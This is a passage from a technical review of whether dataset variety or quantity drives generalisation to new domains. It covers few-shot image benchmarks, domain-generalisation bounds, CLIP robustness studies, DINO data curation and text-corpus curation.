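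GEOM picks datasets in proportion to their size. Excluding the character images, the three small-animal datasets hold 15% of Mini's images but 52% of Extended's. More than half of the training tasks on Extended therefore came from one domain. This imbalance may have cancelled some of the benefit of the extra images.

Apart from the rise in manufacturing described earlier, the leave-one-domain-out scores also show little benefit from Extended's extra images per class. Microscopy stayed at 47%, and the average across the 24 datasets outside manufacturing and printed characters fell slightly, from 61.3% with Mini to 60.4% with Extended. The extra images seem to help with textures but hardly anywhere else.

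The ImageNet row is harder to interpret. Mini beats ImageNet-1k on four of the six datasets, with twice as many classes and a sixteenth of the images. The paper describes the ImageNet version as only comparable on the other two, though it leads by 6.3 points on CIFAR-fs. Mini's advantage could come from its larger number of classes or from its choice of domains. The Mini models trained on every Meta-Album domain except printed characters, so CUB, Aircraft and EuroSat were new datasets, but the training data already included birds, aeroplanes and satellite images.

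Even Micro beats ImageNet-1k by 7 points on EuroSat, and Mini beats it by almost 22. When remote sensing was the left-out domain in the main experiment, training on Mini led by less than 2 points on Meta-Album's own satellite datasets. The test images differ, but the lead on EuroSat is most likely larger because the model had trained on other satellite images.

Something similar may explain the jump on CUB. Meta-Album's Birds dataset grew from 20 classes in Micro to 315 in Mini, and the paper doesn't check how many of CUB's test species are among them. The Aircraft result is better evidence that variety in general helps. Meta-Album's aeroplane dataset has only 21 classes in Mini, hardly more than in Micro, yet the score rose by 10 points, so most of that gain probably came from other datasets. ISIC, the closest to a new domain in the table, has the smallest gain from Micro to Mini, 5.7 points,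 and no version scores far above the 20% expected from guessing.

### How many samples does each domain need?

Theorists study the same trade-off by proving upper limits on a model's error. In earlier analyses, more training domains improve generalisation as long as each has enough data. Zheng (2026) builds on these analyses in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* and asks how much data each domain needs.

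The setting is a yes-or-no classification problem with $E$ training domains and an average of $N$ samples in each. Every domain has its own best possible classifier. The quantity of interest, $\epsilon$, is how much worse a single classifier trained on all the domains does than those best classifiers, averaged over the domains. Zheng adds up two sources of error:

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\chi}{EN}} + \frac{\kappa d}{mN}, \qquad \chi = 2M^2\ln(1/\delta)$$

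The square-root term accounts for chance variation in the samples. It depends on the total number of samples, $EN$, because this variation averages out across domains. $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The other term is the error left after learning one domain's classifier from that domain's own $N$ samples. It grows with $d$, which measures how flexible the classifiers are, and shrinks with $m$, which measures how clearly the two labels separate. Zheng treats $\kappa$ as a constant, although it rises slowly with $N$.

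To guarantee a chosen $\epsilon$, the right-hand side must be no larger than $\epsilon$. Multiplying through by $N$ gives a quadratic in $\sqrt{N}$, whose solution is

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\chi}{2\epsilon^2E} + \frac{\kappa d}{\epsilon m} + \Omega, \qquad \Omega = \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{E}}\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{E}+\frac{4\epsilon\kappa d}{m}}$$

Zheng drops $\Omega$ because it is positive, which leaves a constant divided by the number of domains, $E$, plus a floor. With Zheng's example values ($M=1$, $\delta=0.01$, $m=0.2$, $\kappa d=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$), the published rule is $N \ge 921/E + 50$.

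This rule has two errors that partly offset each other. The paper's $\chi$ is $4M^2\ln(1/\delta)$, twice what its own bound implies, so the 921 should be about 461. But dropping $\Omega$ makes the requirement too low to guarantee the target, because $\Omega$ is always at least as large as the term containing $E$. Twice the shortened figure is always enough, because $\Omega$ never exceeds the other two terms combined. The next table compares the published rule with the full solution, using the corrected $\chi$.

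| Training domains | Per domain, published rule | Per domain, full solution | Total, full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,019 | 1,019 |
| 10 | 142 | 178 | 1,780 |
| 100 | 59 | 77 | 7,660 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 57 | 57,300 |

These figures only illustrate the shape of the rule, since nobody knows the true constants for real datasets. As domains are added, each one needs less data, but the total keeps growing. Once the data needed per domain is close to its floor, ten times as many domains need nearly ten times as much data.

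The bound gives no reason to prefer more domains to more examples. Doubling the number of examples per domain, $N$, shrinks both terms, while doubling the number of domains, $E$, shrinks only the square-root term. If a developer spreads a fixed total of samples over more domains, the square-root term stays the same and the other term grows.

A more serious gap in the proof is that Zheng bounds the error of $E$ separate classifiers, each fitted to its own domain, and then uses that bound as an upper limit for the single classifier trained on all the domains. That limit may be too low, because a classifier fitted to one domain does at least as well on that domain's samples as one fitted to all of them. For example, if two domains contain the same pictures with opposite labels, any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, even though the bound falls towards zero as the number of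 samples grows.

The result therefore assumes that one classifier can do well in every domain, which Zheng wanted to avoid assuming. But if one classifier can, samples from every domain help it learn the same rule, and it is unclear why each domain should need its own minimum number of samples. Zheng's paper includes another bound that depends only on the product $EN$, but Zheng sets it aside because it would allow a single sample per domain. A minimum is plausible for domains that have to be learned separately, but this proof doesn't establish it, and Zheng reports no experiments.

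### What more data cannot remove

For test domains that supplied no training data, Zheng's bound gains a term for the distance between domains. With $E_t$ test domains it is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,M}{E\,E_t}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\Big[d_{JS}(P_t,P_i) + d_{JS}(P_{s_t},P_{s_i})\Big]$$

Here $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. The first distance compares the data from test domain $t$ with the data from training domain $i$. The second compares the same inputs labelled by each domain's best classifier.

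The double sum, divided by $E\,E_t$, is an average over all pairs of training and test domains. A larger $N$ doesn't change this average, and a larger $E$ reduces it only if the new training domains are closer to the test domains than the old ones were. A developer usually can't calculate it, because that would require data from the test domains.

The term can also outweigh the rest of the bound. If the largest possible loss is 1, the bound is uninformative once the two distances add up to more than about 0.35 on average, and for unrelated domains they can reach 1.67. The bound is therefore of little use for a model trained on photographs and tested on microscope images. Because the distances are averaged, adding a distant domain makes the bound worse even if the training data already includes a very similar one, whereas real models may well benefit from one close match. Accuracy on Birds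 rose by ten points with Meta-Album's second release, which added PlantNet, one of the datasets most similar to Birds by Braccaioli and colleagues' measure.

### A bound with separate terms for domains and samples

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, treat domains themselves as random draws from a larger population of domains. A model then has to generalise from the samples in each training domain to the rest of that domain, and from the training domains to the rest of the population. Their bound covers the gap between the expected loss on a new domain and the average training loss. In the notation used above, it is

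$$\text{gap} \;\le\; 2R_{\text{domains}} + 2q\,R_{\text{samples}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\right) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{E\,I^2K}}\right)$$

The two $R$ terms are Rademacher complexities, which measure how well a class of models can fit random labels. $R_{\text{domains}}$ is computed over whole domains, and $R_{\text{samples}}$ over the samples within each one. The constant $q$ limits how fast the loss can change with the prediction. $I$ is larger when the model represents different domains in similar ways, and $K$ describes the curvature of its representation space.

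The third term falls only as $N$ rises, and the last falls as $E$ rises but not as $N$ does. Under this bound, neither more domains nor more samples per domain can make up for a shortage of the other. However, Wang and colleagues take the worst case in each domain separately before averaging, which stops sampling errors in different domains from cancelling out. The third term's failure to fall with more domains may therefore come from the method of proof, as with Zheng's floor. The bound also assumes that domains are drawn at random, which is a poor fit for a collection like Meta-Album, whose makers chose the domains deliberately.

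Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of domains on PACS, OfficeHome and Digits-DG, a set of four digit collections with different fonts, colours and backgrounds. For each of the twelve possible test domains, they trained a pretrained network on one, two or three source domains. They also trained on six, three of which were synthetic domains made by blending the visual styles of pairs of real ones. More sources usually meant a smaller gap. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where the results fluctuated, and clip art in OfficeHome, where the number of sources made little difference.

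Wang and colleagues suggest that photographs may resemble the other PACS styles. Pretraining is at least as likely a reason, since networks of this kind are usually pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Yu and colleagues found that this pretraining already prepares them well for the photographs in PACS.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of whether more domains help more than more examples. Adding a source domain also adds its images, so the total number of images isn't held fixed. The experiment also measures test error minus training error rather than accuracy. Three styles are harder to fit than one, and a rise in training error would shrink this gap even if the model did no better on the test domain.

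### Counting sources in remote sensing

In *More with Less*, Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026) compared variety and quantity within one field, remote sensing. They started from a general model that takes images and text, and trained it further on 80,000 examples from the field. They sorted their tests into seven "domains", which are types of task: detecting objects, outlining them, writing captions, and four kinds of question answering. The number of separate label sources for each type ranged from 19 for detection to 1 for questions that combine street and satellite views.

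Performance tended to keep improving on question types with many sources. On one detection benchmark, precision rose from 24% to 56%. Questions about changes over time had only two closely related sources. Performance on them improved early and then declined, ending below the starting model on two benchmarks. Performance on the street-and-satellite questions rose by only two points.

To compare task types, Ailuro and colleagues measured the fraction of the possible improvement that each achieved. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the number of sources and 0.14 with the number of training samples. With only seven task types, neither correlation is statistically significant ($p=0.24$ and $p=0.79$). Starting scores also complicate the comparison, because gains were generally smaller for tasks that the model already did well. Captioning of ordinary colour images, for example,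 had 11 sources but barely any room to improve. The team calls the trend suggestive.

The paper also reports a more direct follow-up test on a smaller model. Three new runs used fewer sources for selected tasks but kept the total number of samples and training steps the same. Of the 11 scores expected to fall, 9 fell, 1 stayed the same and 1 rose, with an average loss of 2.6 points. The other scores rose by 1.0 on average. The paper gives a $p$-value of 0.04 for this result.

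This experiment has the most relevant design here because it holds the total fixed, but its results are noisy. One captioning score fell by 6.8 points in a run that kept all the captioning sources, and a question-answering score rose by 8.4 in a run that left the question-answering sources unchanged. Such large swings make the average loss of 2.6 points less convincing, especially since each mixture was run only once. The experiment also removed particular datasets, so some of the losses may reflect the quality of those datasets rather than the number that remained. Every source contains remote-sensing tasks, so the experiment, like GEOM's runs with 9, 18 and 27 datasets, tests the effect of adding sources within domains already covered.

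### Enough tasks, or tasks that cover enough ground?

For an in-context learner such as GEOM, each training example is a whole task, so variety among tasks may matter more than variety among images. Researchers study this with artificial problems in which they control the number of tasks. In linear regression, for example, each task has its own hidden list of $d$ coefficients, and the model sees some inputs with their outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. If training uses only a few coefficient lists, the model can memorise them and work out which one applies, but if there are many, it does better to learn a general way of inferring the coefficients from the examples.

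The switch from memorising to generalising can be sharp. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts that Lu and colleagues found a threshold in a simplified model, which memorised when there were fewer training tasks than coefficients and generalised when there were more. Their analysis assumed that the coefficients have no preferred direction and that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment* finds that the threshold remains without either assumption, and that its position doesn't depend on the test tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also reports a shift from memorising to generalising in all its experiments, which include linear regression and a problem about drawing balls from urns.

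Training time also matters, because a model may generalise at first and later memorise its training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes that above a critical number of tasks, this memorisation never begins. GEOM's validation accuracy on Mini peaks early and then declines, which looks similar, but ordinary overfitting to a limited set of images would produce the same curve.

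GEOM has more than enough tasks to meet these thresholds. The 102 classes of the Flowers dataset alone allow 83 million different choices of five classes, but all of those tasks are about flowers. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes the number of tasks from how much of the range of possible tasks they cover. In its linear problems, each task corresponds to a point on a sphere. Training tasks come from a cap around one pole, and test tasks from around the opposite pole, where there was no training data.

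With a small cap, the model learned a specialised solution that failed on the far side of the sphere. Once the cap reached about 120 degrees from the pole, the model learned a general solution that worked over the whole sphere. This threshold barely changed with the number of coefficients. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap of that size covers three quarters of the surface.

This result is the best theoretical support for collecting data from different domains instead of more data from the same ones, because it shows that spread can matter separately from number. It also suggests that a little variety may not be enough. Applying the result to images would require an equivalent of the angle that measures how much of the range of visual tasks a collection covers. The number of domains or datasets is only a rough substitute.

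## Do web-scale image collections generalise to new domains, and does mixing them help?

A large web crawl covers far more kinds of image than thirty small datasets, and models trained on one score well on tests of unusual images. But the crawl usually contains the test domain too. When researchers removed that domain from the training data, accuracy on it fell by more than half. Mixing several web sources tends to produce a model whose robustness falls between that of models trained on the best and worst source alone.

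Most of the evidence comes from CLIP. OpenAI trained the original version on 400 million web images with their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns text into a vector of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) between each image and its own caption, relative to mismatched pairs. To classify an image, a researcher writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples of the classes.

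### Measuring robustness

Researchers often test CLIP on ImageNet and on variants with different kinds of pictures. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected using the original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures.

A model with higher ImageNet accuracy usually scores higher on the variants as well, so a raw score says little about robustness. Effective robustness is the accuracy under a shift beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts:

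$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big), \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b$$

Here $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to a group of ordinary ImageNet models. Most of those models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models score about 6 points lower. If a CLIP model scored 75% on ImageNet, it would score about 69% on ImageNet-V2. The baseline predicts 63%, so the model's effective robustness would be about 6 points.

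Training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same, so effective robustness helps to separate the effect of which data is used from the effect of how much is used.

### The choice of images matters more than the captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions used in training, the captions used in testing, and the loss function. Earlier subsampling experiments had ruled out the number of training images.

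One study tested the effect of training on captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. On most of the distribution-shift tests, the two models had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP.

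They then ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP is robust. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They fine-tuned a network trained on the images alone, using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness.

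Fang and colleagues conclude that a "more diverse" choice of training images is the main cause. The experiments support the claim that the choice of images is the main cause, but they don't establish that diversity is the reason. YFCC might simply contain more pictures like those in the tests.

Later work also suggests that training methods matter more than this result implies. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports tuning a CLIP recipe while keeping the data fixed. One change raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and average accuracy on six robustness tests by 1.1 points. Another raised them by 0.3 and 0.9 points. The robustness gains are not adjusted for ImageNet accuracy, so part of them may be predictable from the higher ImageNet scores. They are also small compared with the effect of removing a domain from the data.

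### Taking the drawings out of a web crawl

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of CLIP's success with drawings comes from drawings in its training data. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed near-duplicates of test images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and found that CLIP still did well. But this left other sketches in place, and the 2024 analysis found that renditions, such as drawings, still made up at least 6.4% of the pruned dataset.

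This time the team removed the whole domain. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and labelled 19,000 by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting a picture with fine surface detail as natural and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. One person did the labelling at 750 to 1,000 images an hour, so the first pass took about 19 to 25 hours. The team used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers that sorted the remaining images.

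They set the programs' acceptance thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted in a validation set were correctly classified. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. Nearly two thirds of the pool went into neither dataset. They also used the programs to clean the test sets, several of which mixed the two domains.

The next table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each. Accuracies are averages over the cleaned test sets.

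| Training images | Share of clear renditions | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | close to 0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Same, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | about 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions falls from 39.6% to 17.8% when the training set contains no renditions, and from 40.7% to 22.0% on the original, uncleaned tests. The natural-only model does at least as well as the others on natural pictures, so it isn't a worse model in general. The result doesn't seem to depend on scale. With 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million training images, the natural-only model had about 0.4 times the random-sample model's accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

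Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in each subset, so LAION-Natural could have too few images of some classes. But accuracy on natural tests did not change, so this is unlikely to explain such a large fall. A few renditions probably also remain in LAION-Natural, in which case 17.8% is slightly too high.

The experiment explains part of what Fang and colleagues found. Diverse training data helped models recognise renditions largely because it included renditions. LAION-Natural still gave the same effective robustness as ordinary LAION on shifts among photographs, well above ImageNet's, so a broad collection of web photographs seems to prepare a model for new angles and backgrounds.

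Relatively few drawings were enough to recover the lost performance, and even fewer when the model had more photographs to learn from. The paper's text gives the best mixture as one to three natural images per rendition, but a chart caption gives it as one to three renditions per natural image, so only an even split fits both.

### Leaving out one style while keeping the others

LAION-Natural is close to a single domain, whereas a collection of small datasets covers many, on the assumption that together they prepare a model for a domain missing from training. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using training sets of comparable size. Most of the experiments on adding domains or datasets had not kept size comparable.

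The experiments started from captioned photographs and added images in other styles from DomainNet, a benchmark with clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. The table shows accuracy on sketches of one fixed group of classes, and every model's training data included photographs of those classes.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
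| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the photograph-only model and the one that had seen the right sketches, leaving 14 points. This is good evidence that variety across domains helps with a missing domain, separately from the number of images. The same pattern held with base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images, with other network designs and with ordinary classifiers.

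Partial coverage of the test domain can slightly reduce accuracy, as the third row shows. Kempf and colleagues suggest that when all the training sketches show certain classes, the model learns to treat any sketch as evidence for one of those classes. Adding sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test removed that shortcut, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

Adding some styles individually raised accuracy a lot, while adding others lowered it slightly. Generalisation to doodles failed. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from other classes. Its internal processing of doodles shared fewer features with other styles, so what it learned from, say, photographs of a class helped little in recognising doodles of that class.

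Sketches closely resemble some of the other styles, and their classes had already appeared in photographs. A left-out domain in Meta-Album is harder in one respect, because its classes are also new. The doodle result suggests that a model trained on a varied collection can still fail on a domain that shares few visual features with the rest.

### Small datasets added to CLIP

Researchers studying domain generalisation now often fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on a few small datasets and test it on a domain left out of fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues had shown that ImageNet pretraining can account for much of the score in such tests, and CLIP's pretraining data are far broader than ImageNet.

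Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for what predicts success on five standard benchmarks, including PACS and OfficeHome. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image was a fairly weak predictor. A much better one was the cosine similarity, before fine-tuning, between a test image and a caption with its correct label. They call this alignment, and it measures how well pretraining taught the model to connect the image with its label.

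They discarded images with very low alignment, many of which were mislabelled, and those with very high alignment, which often had the label written in the picture. They then split the rest at a score of 0.21. The table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, had the highest average of the single methods compared.

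| Model | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Plain fine-tuning on the small datasets made the model six points worse than leaving it alone, while CLIPood made it almost seven points better.

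Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining rather than learning new general features. The low scores on poorly aligned images fit that view, but other details weaken it. CLIPood improves on CLIP without fine-tuning by more on poorly aligned images (9.0 points) than on well-aligned ones (5.7), so fine-tuning teaches the model something there. Most of CLIPood's shortfall on poorly aligned images comes from one benchmark of wildlife-camera pictures. Without that benchmark, its average on poorly aligned images is 66.4%, against 74.0% for the model that also trained on the test domain. Poorly aligned images are also harder in general, often because the object is small, and even the model that trained on the test domain scores 15 points lower on them than on well-aligned images.

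*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) also addresses the problem of contaminated tests, evaluating CLIP on 33 datasets at varying distances from its training data. Its results suggest that the fine-tuning methods CLIP needs for data it has truly never seen differ from those that do well on the usual benchmarks.

### Does a mixture inherit the strengths of its sources?

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP on six sources of 5 to 15 million captioned images each: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (hand-picked Reddit forums), Shutterstock (a stock-photo site) and WIT (Wikipedia).

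No source was best at everything. Shutterstock did best on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia's images were carefully curated but did not consistently beat minimally filtered sources. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise found that two large training collections gave CLIP different strengths across visual factors such as shape and pattern, and neither was always better.

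In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, mixing image sources gave lower effective robustness than training on the best source alone. They combined 7.5 million images each from YFCC and LAION, matching the 15 million used for each source alone. The mixture's effective robustness was between that of the two sources, even when they used all 30 million images. When they varied the proportions at a fixed total, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. An equal mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million images from each, was less robust on each shift than the best single source for that shift.

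They also trained a separate model on each source and averaged the models' outputs. Weighting the outputs equally gave the same effective robustness as training one model on the merged data. A developer who already has a model for each source can therefore estimate how robust a model trained on the mixture would be before training it.

### Why a mixture ends up in between

Nguyen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of classification. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each image is a list of $d$ numbers:

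$$x = y\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

The vector $\theta$ is the direction that separates the classes in a given source. Photographs and sketches of cats and dogs would have different directions, because different features distinguish the animals in each. The simplest classifier estimates $\theta$ by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the training images, then labels a new image by the sign of its inner product with that estimate.

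Suppose a test set has its own direction $\theta_t$, and let $\rho_t$ measure how strong its signal is relative to its noise. For large $d$, the classifier's accuracy on that test is

$$\text{Acc}_t = \Phi\big(s\,\rho_t\cos(\theta_t,\theta)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. The cosine is high when the training source separates the classes in nearly the same way as the test does. The factor $s$ depends on the number of training images, their noise and the training method, but it is the same for every test.

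Comparing an original test (1) with a shifted one (2) makes $s$ cancel:

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_2)}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_1)} = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

On a suitably scaled chart, all models trained on the same source therefore lie on a single line through the point for random guessing. Training on more data moves a model along this line, and only a different source changes the line's slope. This explains the finding that the amount of data hardly affects effective robustness.

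Training on a mixture of sources $A$ and $B$, with a share $p$ from $A$, amounts to using the direction $\bar\theta = p\,\theta_A + (1-p)\,\theta_B$. Writing the cosines as dot products shows that the new slope is proportional to

$$\frac{p\,(\theta_2\cdot\theta_A) + (1-p)\,(\theta_2\cdot\theta_B)}{p\,(\theta_1\cdot\theta_A) + (1-p)\,(\theta_1\cdot\theta_B)}$$

Adding the numerators of two fractions, and separately their denominators, gives a fraction between the two, provided both denominators are positive. For example, 1/2 and 3/4 give 4/6. Here the denominators are positive if each source alone does better than guessing on the original test, and the mixture's slope then lies between those of its sources.

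This result concerns the slope, and accuracy can behave differently. Nguyen and colleagues' expression for $s$ grows without limit as images are added, whereas the exact value levels off at 1, though both give the same slope. Suppose data are plentiful, so that $s$ is close to 1, and take $\rho_2 = 1$. If two equally strong sources point 45 degrees to either side of the shifted test's direction, each alone scores about 76% on it. An equal mixture points straight at the test and scores 84%, even though its slope is still between theirs. Despite "dilution", then, mixing can raise accuracy on both tests at once, but effective robustness is designed to discount such improvements.

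The same model helps explain why automated curation can work. If a program favours training images consistent with an existing, more robust model, the average direction of the remaining data shifts towards that model's. The expected slope then improves, but not beyond the filtering model's. LAION's makers did something similar when they used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions.

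### How much depends on the reference test

The size of CLIP's robustness gains depends on which test set is used as the reference, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. Models trained on YFCC looked more robust than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to do worse on a reference test that differs from its training data. Its score on the shifted test is predicted from that reference score, so the prediction is lower and the actual score looks better by comparison.

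Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy under distribution shift from two reference tests, one for each training source. Average effective robustness fell from 2.59 points to 0.77 for YFCC models, from 5.96 to about zero for LAION models, and from 3.32 to 0.16 for models trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION. On sketches, the two-test prediction explained 94% of the variation in accuracy between models, compared with 28% for a prediction from the ImageNet test alone.

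This result undercuts the idea that web data make a model generally more resilient, but it is consistent with the finding that the choice of data matters. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains some renditions, as LAION itself does, so a model's score on it already partly reflects its skill with drawings. Once that skill is accounted for, little is left to explain. This result and the LAION-Natural experiment suggest that web-trained models do well on drawings largely because their training data include them.

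### What this means for a collection of small datasets

A developer who knows which shift to expect may do best by training mostly on the source that suits it. A mixture gives some protection when the shift is unknown. Suppose a model trained on source A scores 60% on sketches and 30% on odd camera angles, one trained on source B scores the reverse, and one trained on a mixture scores 45% on both. The mixture isn't the best choice for either test, but its worst score is 15 points higher than with either source alone.

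That protection can come with only a small loss in performance. In the LAION experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions lowered the score on the cleaned natural tests by 0.7 points and raised the score on renditions by 23 points. Mixing looks less attractive in the YFCC and LAION experiment because both sources were already broad. The datasets in a collection like Meta-Album are much narrower, so one alone is unlikely to substitute well for the whole collection, although none of these experiments tested that directly.

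Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately and taking more images from the better ones. This requires knowing where each image came from, so it helps to keep the sources apart.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives some support for combining good sources. It compares four newer published CLIP models of the same size. The one trained on several high-quality datasets was the most robust to corrupted images, while using a much larger crawl without extra quality control added little. The models may also differ in training recipe, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. All four had similar failure rates on ImageNet-R, between 6.3% and 9.5%. The paper takes this to mean that artistic styles are largely independent of the training data. But crawls of this size normally contain plenty of art, and the LAION-Natural result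 shows that models do worse on artistic styles without it.

### Small curated sets as search queries

The best-known recent image models trained without captions or labels use small curated datasets differently, to select training images from the web. Meta's DINOv2 learns by matching different views of the same picture, a form of self-supervised training. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) describes how DINOv2's training set was built, starting with roughly 1 to 10 million "seed" images from curated sources such as ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks. A network turns these and 1.2 billion web images into lists of numbers, and a program selects web images similar to the seeds, producing a training set of 142 million images.

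The small datasets determine what the model learns about, and the crawl supplies most of the examples. This saves a lot of manual checking but loses one of the main benefits of a small collection, because nobody has looked at most of the selected images. The paper warns that an attacker could exploit this by planting harmful images on the web.

Its successor, *DINOv3* (2025), draws on public Instagram posts and combines several kinds of selected data, including images retrieved in a similar way. It also keeps one curated dataset, ImageNet-1k, partly separate, as each training batch contains either only ImageNet-1k images or a mixture of all the other data.

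*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) objects that this curation is aimed at benchmarks. The training sets for both DINO models include images found by using benchmark images as search queries, as well as benchmark training images themselves, sometimes repeated up to 100 times. The paper argues that this produces good scores now but may make a model fragile on different data later. It recommends large, varied and minimally curated web data instead.

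The concern is reasonable, because a benchmark that shaped the training data is a poor test of generalisation to unseen domains. But the proposed alternative still involves some selection. Product pictures and images full of text dominate the raw web data, so the team adjusts how often each image appears, partly according to how hard it is for a model to reconstruct. A direct test of the fragility argument would remove every seed image from one domain, rebuild the training set from the remaining seeds, and compare the resulting model's performance on that domain with that of a model trained on minimally curated data.

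## Does curated text still win when compute is plentiful?

A developer can curate text by assembling a corpus from chosen sources, such as court rulings, textbooks and computer code, or by filtering a web crawl to keep the better pages. Collections of small datasets are assembled, but most experiments on text test filtering. Filtering helps a lot when compute is limited. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, the unfiltered crawl can do better, at least in small experiments. There is less evidence about assembling. In the best recent test, models trained on chosen sources roughly matched other models of equal compute, but they did better on academic questions than on everyday ones.

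Like the original Dolma, the recent Dolma 3 Mix combines the two methods. *SwaFlow* (2026) puts it at 6.35 trillion tokens, with 76% of the text from Common Crawl, 14% from scientific PDFs, 7% from computer code, and the rest from mathematical text, research papers and Wikipedia. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a larger collection drawn from 152 open datasets, although a handful of laboratories supplied most of the text. Held's team considers relatively low-quality documents useful because a model will encounter messy text in use, and it controls how often each kind of document appears in training.

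### Chosen sources against filtered web text

The Pile, released in 2020, combines 22 hand-picked sources, including research papers, books, code, medical and legal texts, forums and one scrape of Common Crawl. Its creators left out some candidates as too toxic or explicit. Longpre and colleagues compared the Pile with C4, a filtered snapshot of Common Crawl from 2019. The Pile's documents were 2.4 times as long on average and scored higher for quality and readability, but they also contained more personal information, such as names, addresses and emails. Choosing good sources therefore doesn't protect privacy unless somebody also checks the documents.

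Penedo and colleagues argued the opposite in 2023 with RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered web pages for the Falcon language models. They claimed that web data alone can outperform curated corpora. If they are right, developers gain little from assembling sources and would do better to improve their filters.

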